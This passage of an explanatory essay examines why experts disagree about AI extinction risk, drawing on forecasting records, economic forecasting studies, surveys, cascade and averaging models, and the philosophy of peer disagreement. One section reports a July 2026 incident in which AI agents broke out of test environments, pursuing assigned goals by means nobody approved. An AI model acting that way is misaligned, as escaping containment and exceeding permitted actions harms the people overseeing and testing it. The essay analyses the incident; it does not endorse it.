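The usual reply to this pessimism is that debates are for the audience. Soares himself agrees. He thinks that arguments persuade plenty of people, though rarely the person they were meant for, and that arguing with opponents helps expose weak points in one's own case. An undecided listener has no public position to defend and can compare both sides at once. Koçak and colleagues also intend their maps of the arguments mainly for observers. But a better speaker can win over an audience as easily as a better argument can, and the 2023 project measured only its participants' opinions.

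## How weak and slow evidence keeps disagreement alive

The 2023 debate changed few minds, and several of the people who lowered their estimates did so in response to events. In many professions, events settle disagreements. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can wait for the test result, and after enough patients each learns how much to trust the other. Experts on AI catastrophe get almost no such feedback. The AI forecasts that can already be checked are mostly about test scores and company revenues, and accuracy on those has so far given no indication of who is right about extinction.

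### What experts need in order to learn

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein worked out when professional experience turns into real skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often superb. They expected to disagree but mostly didn't. They concluded that skill needs an environment regular enough that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and a chance to learn those signs through many cases and good feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns has both. She sees many infants, and blood tests soon show which ones had an infection.

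In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein, who cite the study, blame the task, because "large-scale historical developments are too complex to be forecast".

AI catastrophe looks harder to forecast on every count. There are no repeated cases to learn from, so experts compare it to earlier technologies or extinct animals, and they disagree about which comparison to use. A researcher who is 40 today would have to live to 114 to find out whether a forecast for 2100 was right. Companies also replace their AI systems within months, so patterns that experts learn from one generation may not hold for the next.

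People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the patients he suspected. With AI, people could make the opposite mistake. If warnings lead companies to take precautions that work, the people who gave the warnings will look like alarmists.

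Someone can be an expert in one part of a job and a novice in another. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. An AI researcher who has trained hundreds of models may have an excellent sense of which ones will work, but she has had no practice predicting extinction. She may not notice the difference, because confidence often depends on how neatly a person's information fits together, not on how good it is. A safety researcher with a tidy theory of how AI takes over may be overconfident for the same reason.

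Even if people survived to check a forecast of extinction, the result would settle little. Suppose a worried expert puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The worried expert then gives survival a 90% chance and the sceptic gives it 99.9%, so survival would favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11. An onlooker who began undecided between them would end up giving the sceptic just a 53% chance of being right. Ten years without extinction would raise that chance only from 50% to 50.4%, if the worried expert had spread the risk evenly over the period. Extinction would favour the worried expert by 100 to 1, but nobody would be left to learn from it.

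### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked much sooner, and most of the early ones underestimated it. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on standard tests. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that progress exceeded nearly everything the forecasters had thought likely, and that he and the experts he spoke to had underestimated it too. He then registered his own forecasts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, his forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated, while the superforecasters he had commissioned fell short by the widest margins.

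The 2022 tournament allows a larger check. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
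| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the results aren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

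Over all 38 questions, though, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The questions also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, and the superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Anyone who trusts specialists because they foresaw more AI progress should also consider their climate technology forecasts.

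Participants comfortably beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Metaculus reports that its AI forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines, though this is the website's analysis of its own performance.

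Members of LEAP, the institute's panel of experts, have made similar mistakes since. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published them. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so an error that looks like five years was a difference of about three problems. The leading models had each solved one problem, and three between them, before GPT-5.2 solved five. The 14% forecast amounted to about two.

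The panel's spring 2026 forecasts for METR's measure of task length became outdated almost as quickly. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Mythos. The experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts for the end of the year were less than half an hour longer.

Some forecasters do seem to have learned from being surprised. The same survey wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly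 halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

The same people answered, so a change of membership can't explain this. But the averages don't show that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The published summary doesn't show whether individuals' forecasts ended up closer together. The scale also measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous, so two people could agree that it will matter as much as agriculture and still disagree as much as ever about whether anyone will survive it.

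### Why good scores don't separate the two sides

If worried forecasters were consistently more or less accurate than sceptical ones, that would be a reason to trust one side on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a pattern among the tournament's participants, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to questions about 2100. It could also be that 38 questions, many of them not about AI, are too few to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

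The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. A sceptic who always forecasts no change would have the same good record whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expect machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 with people who expect this later. The 421 forecasters had made predictions for the end of 2025:

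| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

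People with early dates tended to predict higher test scores, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall than those of people with later dates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample provides little evidence about committed sceptics, though, because most participants came through the survey organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

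Epoch AI also explains why even a perfect forecast of test scores might not narrow the disagreement. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think the tests reveal about progress towards AGI, so both could correctly predict the same score for next year and have no reason to change their views.

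Forecasting revenue or accidents instead of test scores might help, since these are closer to what people disagree about. But each side could cite the 2025 results in its favor. Revenue grew almost fivefold, which suggests that AI is becoming useful faster than even optimists thought, while the public hardly noticed.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a search for early signs that predict longer-term progress. The results would show who understands AI development, but they would show who understands its consequences only if the organisers could find milestones on which worried and sceptical experts differ. Questions that are easy to score may also differ from the question that matters, as when LEAP asked experts to predict their colleagues' votes instead of the probability of rapid progress.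 *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* proposes asking for that probability directly and adding separate questions for scoring.

Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 are more promising. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so if he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. On a question like this, each year without the event is weak evidence for those who thought it less likely, while the other side gets strong evidence only if the event happens.

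### What economists learn from being wrong every year

Economic forecasters receive the feedback that AI forecasters lack, and they still don't converge. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, studied monthly predictions of American growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, made by about 26 professional forecasters at a time. Each forecaster predicted the figure for a calendar year, starting 24 months before that year ended. The average standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points, fell as the end approached:

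| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The forecasters could disagree because they had different information about the present or because they had different priors, meaning beliefs about where growth and inflation settle in the long run. Different information should matter most in short-range forecasts and different priors in long-range ones, because the effect of current conditions fades. Suppose 95% of any unusual strength in the economy carries over from one month to the next. After 24 months, only 29% is left (0.95 to the power of 24). If Ana thinks the economy is now growing one percentage point faster than Ben does, this accounts for only about 0.3 points of difference between their forecasts for two years ahead.

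Economic forecasters disagreed most at long range. Patton and Timmermann fitted a model in which forecasters could differ both in their information and in their priors or models of the economy. Removing the differences in information did not make the fit noticeably worse, but removing the differences in priors or models did. Individual forecasters also tended to stay optimistic or pessimistic. For forecasts up to a year ahead, a forecaster in the most optimistic third on growth had a 63% chance of being there again the following year, compared with 33% if positions were random. On longer forecasts, both optimists and pessimists stayed in their group more than half the time.

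Each year the forecasters could see from the official figures who had been right. Their predictions for that year had converged by then, but their predictions for the next year were as far apart as before. The spread didn't shrink over the 18 years, and forecasters with a longer record in the survey disagreed about as much as newer ones. During recessions, when conditions were unusual, the growth forecasters disagreed more and seem to have relied more on their priors.

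The pattern isn't universal. Patton and Timmermann's model couldn't fully explain how much forecasters disagreed about inflation in the last few months of the year being forecast. Andrade, Crump and colleagues (2014), in *Fundamental Disagreement*, found that at longer horizons disagreement falls for growth, stays fairly flat for inflation and rises for the central bank's interest rate. The growth finding seems to contradict Patton and Timmermann's. Part of the reason may be that their forecasters were predicting a fixed calendar year, most of which was already over by the last month. Both studies found that professionals disagree about the distant future as well as the next few months, and Andrade and colleagues found disagreement about the very long run too.

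Economic booms fade, so this year's growth is a poor guide to growth in ten years. AI systems usually keep the abilities they gain, so news about AI could stay informative for longer. But a forecast about catastrophe in 2100 also depends on how future systems will behave and how governments will react, and today's news reveals little about either. If priors about next year's growth can survive 18 annual corrections, a few surprising test results can easily leave priors about extinction in place.

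### Does learning about AI safety make experts worry?

Perhaps what experts lack is reading, not feedback. Severin Field put this idea to the test in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which reports a survey of 111 people with machine-learning experience. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading conference, so about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew various ideas:

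| Concept | What it means | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI with very different goals seeking the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser | 77% |
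| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model to make few errors on sample data | 43% |

Field writes in the abstract that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The gap in knowledge is therefore smaller than the abstract suggests, though still large. It also extends beyond safety, since more than four in ten respondents barely knew empirical risk minimisation, a basic term in machine-learning theory.

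People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The more familiar someone was with instrumental convergence, the less likely they were to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in this opinion.

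Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. But people who were already worried may have sought out the safety literature, or a taste for abstract argument may draw people to both the literature and the worry. The safety researchers in the sample may also account for much of the link between familiarity and worry. There were only about ten of them, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, but they knew the terms far better than the others. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. People who work in safety are a selected group, so their answers don't show how reading the literature would affect everyone else's views.

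People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives, which is close to the central claim of instrumental convergence, a term most of them hardly knew.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the type of passage made little difference. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, roughly 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also limited exposure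 to the arguments, though the sceptics in the 2023 project had much more and their median estimate barely moved.

The survey is more useful as a description of which opinions tend to occur together. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that people could switch it off and that the risks are exaggerated. Others thought that advanced AI would develop drives of its own and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are loose clusters in a small sample, but whether someone sees AI as a controllable tool could easily determine how they interpret an accident.

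### The July 2026 break-in as shared evidence

Worried and sceptical experts drew different lessons from the break-in at Hugging Face. Hinton's warning about the agents and LeCun's complaint about the test environments don't conflict, since the environments may have been leaky and the agents alarmingly capable. LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked to do is reassuring to someone who thinks of AI as a tool, because the fault then lies with whoever gave the instructions, but it would frighten someone who fears that AI will pursue an assigned goal by means nobody approved.

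Neither Hinton nor LeCun is known to have given a probability of catastrophe before July and again afterwards in answer to the same question. Hinton's September figure of 10% is at the bottom of his usual range, but reports differ too much on what that range measures to show whether the break-in changed his estimate. LeCun rejects such numbers. Without earlier forecasts, each can interpret the event to fit what he already believed, and an onlooker can't tell whether either was surprised.

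The large surveys don't show whether the break-in changed people's views. AI Impacts' latest answers and LEAP's spring wave both predate it, and the Cybernews poll that followed had no earlier round for comparison. Participants in the 2023 project had said in advance how they would react if testers found that AI models could survive and spread on their own, but a break-in during a test doesn't meet that condition by itself. The institute could still get a comparison by asking LEAP's panel the spring questions again, though any change in the answers might reflect other events since May.

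If LeCun's explanation is right, such break-ins should stop once companies build better test environments, which people could check. Suppose both sides agreed on a standard for those environments. Suppose they also agreed, to use invented figures, that the chance of another break-in within a year is 50% if AI is heading for catastrophe but only 5% if it isn't. A year without one would lower a worried expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 20% to about 12%, a bigger change than eight weeks of debate produced in the concerned group's median. A sceptic's estimate would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. Another break-in would raise the worried expert's estimate to 71% and the sceptic's only to 1%.

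## How deference can hide or create agreement

Experts who learn little from events can still learn from one another. An expert defers when she moves towards someone else's view because he holds it, whether or not she knows his reasons. Deferring can correct her mistakes, but it can also spread one person's mistake through a whole field. Someone who sees only the experts' estimates would see convergence in both cases.

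### Averaging and shared errors

Experts have a reason to defer to one another because an average estimate is often more accurate than an individual one. Suppose 100 experts estimate a probability, and each estimate is typically 20 percentage points away from the figure that the available evidence supports. If their errors are independent, some guess too high and others too low, so most of the error cancels when the estimates are averaged. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of these 100 estimates is typically off by only 2 points. Most of the experts would do better to adopt the average than to keep their own estimates.

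Errors that experts share don't cancel. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ (zero if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), then averaging *n* estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, 100 experts are equivalent to about five independent ones (100 divided by 20.8). Adding more experts hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five in this case.

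Each expert's error has a part that is hers alone and a part that everyone shares. Averaging removes only the individual part, which is also the only part that makes experts differ from one another. With 100 experts who are each typically off by 20 points, the figures are:

| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation across experts | Typical error of their average | Equivalent number of independent experts |
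|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 2 points | 100 |
| 0.2 | 18 points | 9 points | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 6 points | 19 points | 1.1 |

If experts started copying one another and this raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.9, the spread of their survey answers would fall by about two thirds. The average answer would be about half as accurate, even though each expert would be just as accurate as before.

Nobody can measure how correlated experts' errors are in their estimates of extinction risk, because there is no known answer to compare the estimates with. The errors are probably correlated to some degree, since experts read many of the same papers and follow the same test scores, and so can make the same mistake without deferring to anyone. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI progress, so averaging the two groups' forecasts wouldn't have corrected the error.

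### How a herd forms, and how it breaks up

People can also ignore good evidence by reasoning correctly from what others do. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modelled people who choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. An information cascade begins when someone rationally follows the earlier choices regardless of her own evidence.

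Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to sign a statement that a new AI design is dangerous. At the outset, the design is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each researcher has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and wants only to choose correctly.

Ana chooses first and follows her evidence. Ben can infer Ana's evidence from her choice. If his own evidence points the same way, he makes the same choice. If it points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Cara then sees both choices. If Ana and Ben have both signed, Cara should sign even if her own evidence points to safety, because theirs outweighs it. Her signature therefore reveals nothing about her evidence, so every later researcher is in the same position as Cara.

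| Evidence that Ana and Ben have | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | Everyone follows the right answer |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | Right cascade 10.5%, wrong cascade 10.5%, no cascade yet 21% |
| Both wrong | 9% | Everyone follows the wrong answer |

After two people, the chance of a right cascade is 59.5% and the chance of a wrong one is 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases, Ana and Ben have made opposite choices, so Cara is in the same position as Ana was. The process repeats until a cascade begins, and the chance that the cascade is wrong is 19.5/79, or about 25%.

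A researcher working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and a crowd of any size whose members follow earlier opinions does only slightly better. If eleven of them instead voted secretly and took the majority answer, they would be wrong about 8% of the time. The crowd that follows earlier opinions does worse because it uses only the first few people's evidence.

An expert who speaks first can make this worse. If Ana's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, Ben should follow her even when his own evidence disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The herd is then wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if Ana were slightly less reliable than the others, because Ben would then use his own evidence. They suggest that hearing from the best-informed members last may help a group,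 but they doubt that groups would naturally choose this order.

Cascades are also fragile. Suppose that Ana and Ben signed and a thousand researchers followed. Only the first two signatures carry information. They are about three times as likely if the design is dangerous as if it is safe (59.5% against 19.5%), so they raise the odds of danger from even to about 3 to 1. A researcher who understands this, but whose own evidence points to safety, divides those odds by 2.3 (70% over 30%). The result still favors danger, at about 1.3 to 1, so she signs.

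Then a laboratory publishes a test that suggests the design is safe. Tests of this kind are right only 60% of the time, so the result divides the odds by 1.5. The same researcher's odds are now about 0.9 to 1, so they don't sign. Someone whose private evidence points to danger still signs. Because the thousand extra signatures didn't change the odds, a published test weaker than each person's own evidence was enough to make their choices depend on that evidence again.

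Regular public evidence therefore protects a group from lasting mistakes. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' calculations, private evidence is right 75% of the time, and a line of 1,000 people has an 81% chance of ending in the right cascade. With an average of one piece of public evidence along the way, the chance rises to 86%, and with ten it reaches 98%.

In the model, people can choose only yes or no. The article notes that when people can choose from a continuous range, their behaviour generally converges on the right answer, because small differences in their choices reveal small differences in what they know. A published probability is a choice from such a range, so forecasts should be less prone to cascades than decisions to sign a letter or join a field. Rounding weakens this protection, because an expert whose evidence moves her from 10% to 11% will probably still say 10%.

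### When people keep averaging

Real experts don't speak once and fall silent. They hear one another's opinions repeatedly, and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces her estimate with a weighted average of the estimates around her, her own included:

new estimate of person *i* = sum over all *j* of *w*ᵢⱼ × old estimate of person *j*

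Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ana starts at 10% and Ben at 40%. Ana gives 80% of the weight to her own view and 20% to Ben's. Ben gives 60% to his own and 40% to Ana's.

| Round | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 40% | 30 |
| 1 | 16% | 28% | 12 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 23.2% | 4.8 |
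| 3 | 19.4% | 21.3% | 1.9 |
| In the long run | 20% | 20% | 0 |

They end nearer to Ana's starting point because Ben gives her view twice the weight she gives his. Her influence on the outcome is two thirds and his is one third, so the weighted average of 10% and 40% is 20%. They would reach 20% whatever the true risk was.

Larger groups reach consensus for the same reason. An average can't lie outside the numbers that go into it, so the highest estimate in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. If everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through others, the people with the most extreme estimates eventually move toward the rest. The group then reaches consensus unless opinions cycle, as they would if Ana and Ben swapped estimates each time. In a connected group, one person who keeps giving some weight to her own view is enough to prevent this.

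The accuracy of the consensus depends on how influence is distributed. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that if people start with independent and unbiased estimates, their consensus approaches the truth as the group grows only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks towards zero. Suppose 1,000 such people are each typically off by 20 points. If they all have equal influence, their consensus is typically off by 0.6 points. If one person has 30% of the influence and the others share the rest equally, it is typically off by 6 points, about the same as the consensus of eleven people with equal influence. A researcher whom few people read may still shape a field if those few are widely read themselves.

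Eger (2013) explains in *Opinion dynamics and wisdom under out-group discrimination* that a single round of averaging can be the best way to combine independent estimates. In later rounds, however, DeGroot's averagers treat what they hear as new information, although much of it is their own earlier opinion coming back to them. The rational speakers in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's dialogues avoid this mistake. Yet Eger cites experiments in which DeGroot's crude model predicted behaviour in networks much better than fully rational updating did.

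Experts on AI risk haven't reached consensus, so they must differ from the people in the model. Perhaps some of them never change their estimates. A single stubborn person in a connected group eventually brings everyone to his view, because the others take it into account while he ignores theirs. Two stubborn people with different views keep the group divided forever. Suppose one stays at 1% and the other at 61%. Ana keeps averaging the first person's estimate with Ben's, and Ben keeps averaging the second person's estimate with Ana's. Ana will settle at 21% and Ben at 41%, wherever they began.

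People may also listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. Each camp then reaches its own consensus, while the gap between the two camps remains. The standard deviation across the whole field would fall because views within each camp no longer differ, and survey researchers might report this as progress towards agreement.

In the version Eger studies, people also move away from their opponents' opinions. Disagreement can then last even though everyone hears everyone else, and strong enough hostility makes it hard for the group to find the truth. An AI researcher would be doing this if they became more worried because a rival had called the danger exaggerated. It is uncertain whether people often react this way. Eger cites a laboratory study that found no strong evidence of it, but the study's design left out group identity, which drives the effect in his model.

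### Should an expert move towards a peer?

Philosophers argue about what an expert should do when an epistemic peer, someone as able and well informed as she is, disagrees with her. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen argued in 2007 that both should become much less confident, since neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake.

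In the same year, Adam Elga defended a general rule of giving a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. Suppose Ana and Ben have been equally good at judging close horse races, and they now disagree about 20 of them. If Ana thinks she is 70% likely to be right in each case, she will expect to have been right in 14 of them. She could then conclude that she is the better judge without checking any results. Elga thought this absurd, and the only way to avoid it is for Ana to start each dispute by giving herself a 50% chance of being right.

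Thomas Kelly objected that the equal-weight rule leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk of catastrophe. Ana weighs it correctly and says 10%, while Ben misreads it and says 60%. Under the rule, both should move to 35%. Kelly thinks they shouldn't have to make equal concessions, because Ana had good reasons for her figure and Ben didn't. He accepts that a peer's opinion is some evidence, and that enough independent peers could outweigh a person's own reading, but he thinks their opinions should be weighed along with the original evidence rather than replace it.

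The weakness of Kelly's position is that Ben also feels sure he has read the evidence correctly. If Ana and Ben each hold their view as firmly as their own reasoning seems to justify, neither will change their mind. Kelly can answer that a rule may be correct even if people often misapply it. That is fair as an account of what the evidence supports, but it does little to help Ana find out whether she is the one who made the mistake.

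The dispute may matter less for AI risk than it seems to, because Elga's rule covers only people who regard each other as peers. Elga pointed out that opponents in a moral dispute, such as the one over abortion, usually also disagree about many related questions. Each therefore thinks the other is wrong about most of the subject, so neither has reason to treat the other as a peer. A worried researcher may likewise think that a sceptic is wrong about how fast AI will improve, what safety tests reveal and whether AI systems will seek power, so she can accept equal weight in principle without changing her view.

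Even two peers willing to compromise would have to decide how to average their estimates, because the equal-weight rule doesn't determine which kind of average is fair. The starting medians in the 2023 debate were 25% and 0.1%. Their simple average is about 12.6%, but taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.8%, a seventh as much.

### Epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues for almost complete deference. In nearly all cases, he thinks, a person should give her own view of a question no more weight than the view of any one of her peers, and her final estimate should follow an idealised consensus of experts. In one example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and his peer Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this would say 60%, and over many such disputes would be more accurate than either of them. Adam and Beatrice know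 everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

Adam can't count his own examination of the leaves as further evidence, because his 80% already includes whatever he learned from it. Lewis applies this to people who think they have found a decisive argument that the experts missed. More often, the experts know the argument and have reasons for not finding it decisive.

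His practical advice is to find the people most likely to know, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. When people apply this advice to AI, the argument becomes one about which experts to trust. AI researchers typically give much higher estimates of the risk than superforecasters, so a modest person who defers to the researchers will worry far more than one who defers to the superforecasters.

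In the discussion below the essay, Lewis says that less modesty would be justified only if there were a fair number of subjects on which a careful outsider could beat the recognised experts, and if outsiders could tell which subjects those were. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that both are true. Lewis replies that the rationalists, the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on better reasoning, have "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". That win is a problem for the modest side because it concerns the subject in dispute. People who had deferred to most AI researchers twenty years ago would probably have ignored the risk.

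In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust argues more narrowly that people of limited ability who work together, as jurors do, are allowed, but not required, to be modest about their own standards of reasoning, that is, to doubt that those standards are among the best available.

Lewis concedes that modesty also causes a problem for the group. Suppose Beatrice takes his advice and moves from 40% to 60%, but Adam stays at 80%. Charlie then forms his own opinion of 40% and wants to average all three. He should get about 53%, the average of 80%, 40% and 40%, but because Beatrice now says 60%, he gets 60%. Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. If hundreds of people had all adjusted to one another, nobody could trace whose evidence was behind the average.

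Deference can therefore help each member and still harm the group. One reader of the essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight, in which each person mixes her own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more the members deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, yet an individual's guess was most accurate when the crowd's average made up about 78% of it. These results are unpublished and depend on the reader's assumptions, but the conflict between individual and group accuracy is real, because someone who copies the average gets a better answer for herself but gives the next person no new information.

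### Reporting two numbers

The usual remedy is for each person to keep two estimates. In *Independent impressions*, MichaelA (2021) defines an independent impression as what someone would believe if she ignored the fact that others disagree, though she may still use their arguments. Her all-things-considered belief also takes the disagreement into account. He recommends being willing to report either, saying which it is, and basing decisions on the all-things-considered belief.

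His own impression, for example, is that a permanent dystopia may well be more likely than human extinction. Few people who have studied these risks seem to agree, so he moves partway towards their view when he decides what to work on, but he still tells people his own impression. In the oak example, Beatrice would say "40% on my own reading, 60% overall", and Charlie could then take the correct average.

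*Independent impression*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, traces the idea to a 2008 blog comment and credits Yudkowsky with the name. In academic philosophy, *Six Roles for Inclination* discusses a similar case, in which a person accepts that the experts are probably right but her original view still seems correct to her. It argues that such inclinations can make a group of inquirers more accurate.

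Asking experts for two estimates, one before deferring to others and one after, would also reveal agreement that deference hides. Suppose Ana and Ben both think the evidence supports a 10% risk from AI. Ana respects a researcher who says 30%, and Ben respects one who says 0%. If each gives that researcher's estimate half the weight, Ana will report 20% and Ben 5%. A survey that records only these final estimates will show a disagreement, even though Ana and Ben read the evidence the same way.

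It may be hard to keep an impression separate from an overall belief. The economist Robin Hanson asked in 2009 how to classify something a person half remembers looking up long ago. One of MichaelA's readers doubted that anyone could hold both views for long without one influencing the other. An expert who has spent ten years among worried colleagues can't easily work out what she would think if she had never met them. Another reader thought that people should act on their impressions too, because their choices of work would then reflect the full range of opinion, whereas people who all acted on a similar overall belief might concentrate on the most popular approach.

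### Who defers to whom on AI risk?

In 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay that put the chance of AI killing everyone at close to 100%. Ben Garfinkel (2022) responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He accepted that newcomers have good reason to defer to people who know more, but argued that they shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than the estimates of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He suspected that excessive deference, directly or through "deference cascades", had left many people more frightened than they needed to be.

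His evidence is a list of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed his small team would build an AI more capable than people, probably by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he expected that a few insights and very little computing power would be enough for a sudden leap in AI, but progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

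Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. The examples are some reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence, but a pioneer who makes bold claims will also have more conspicuous failures than someone who never commits to a claim. The list is evidence about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel offers his impressions and some anecdotes that worried him as evidence of how much they actually do.

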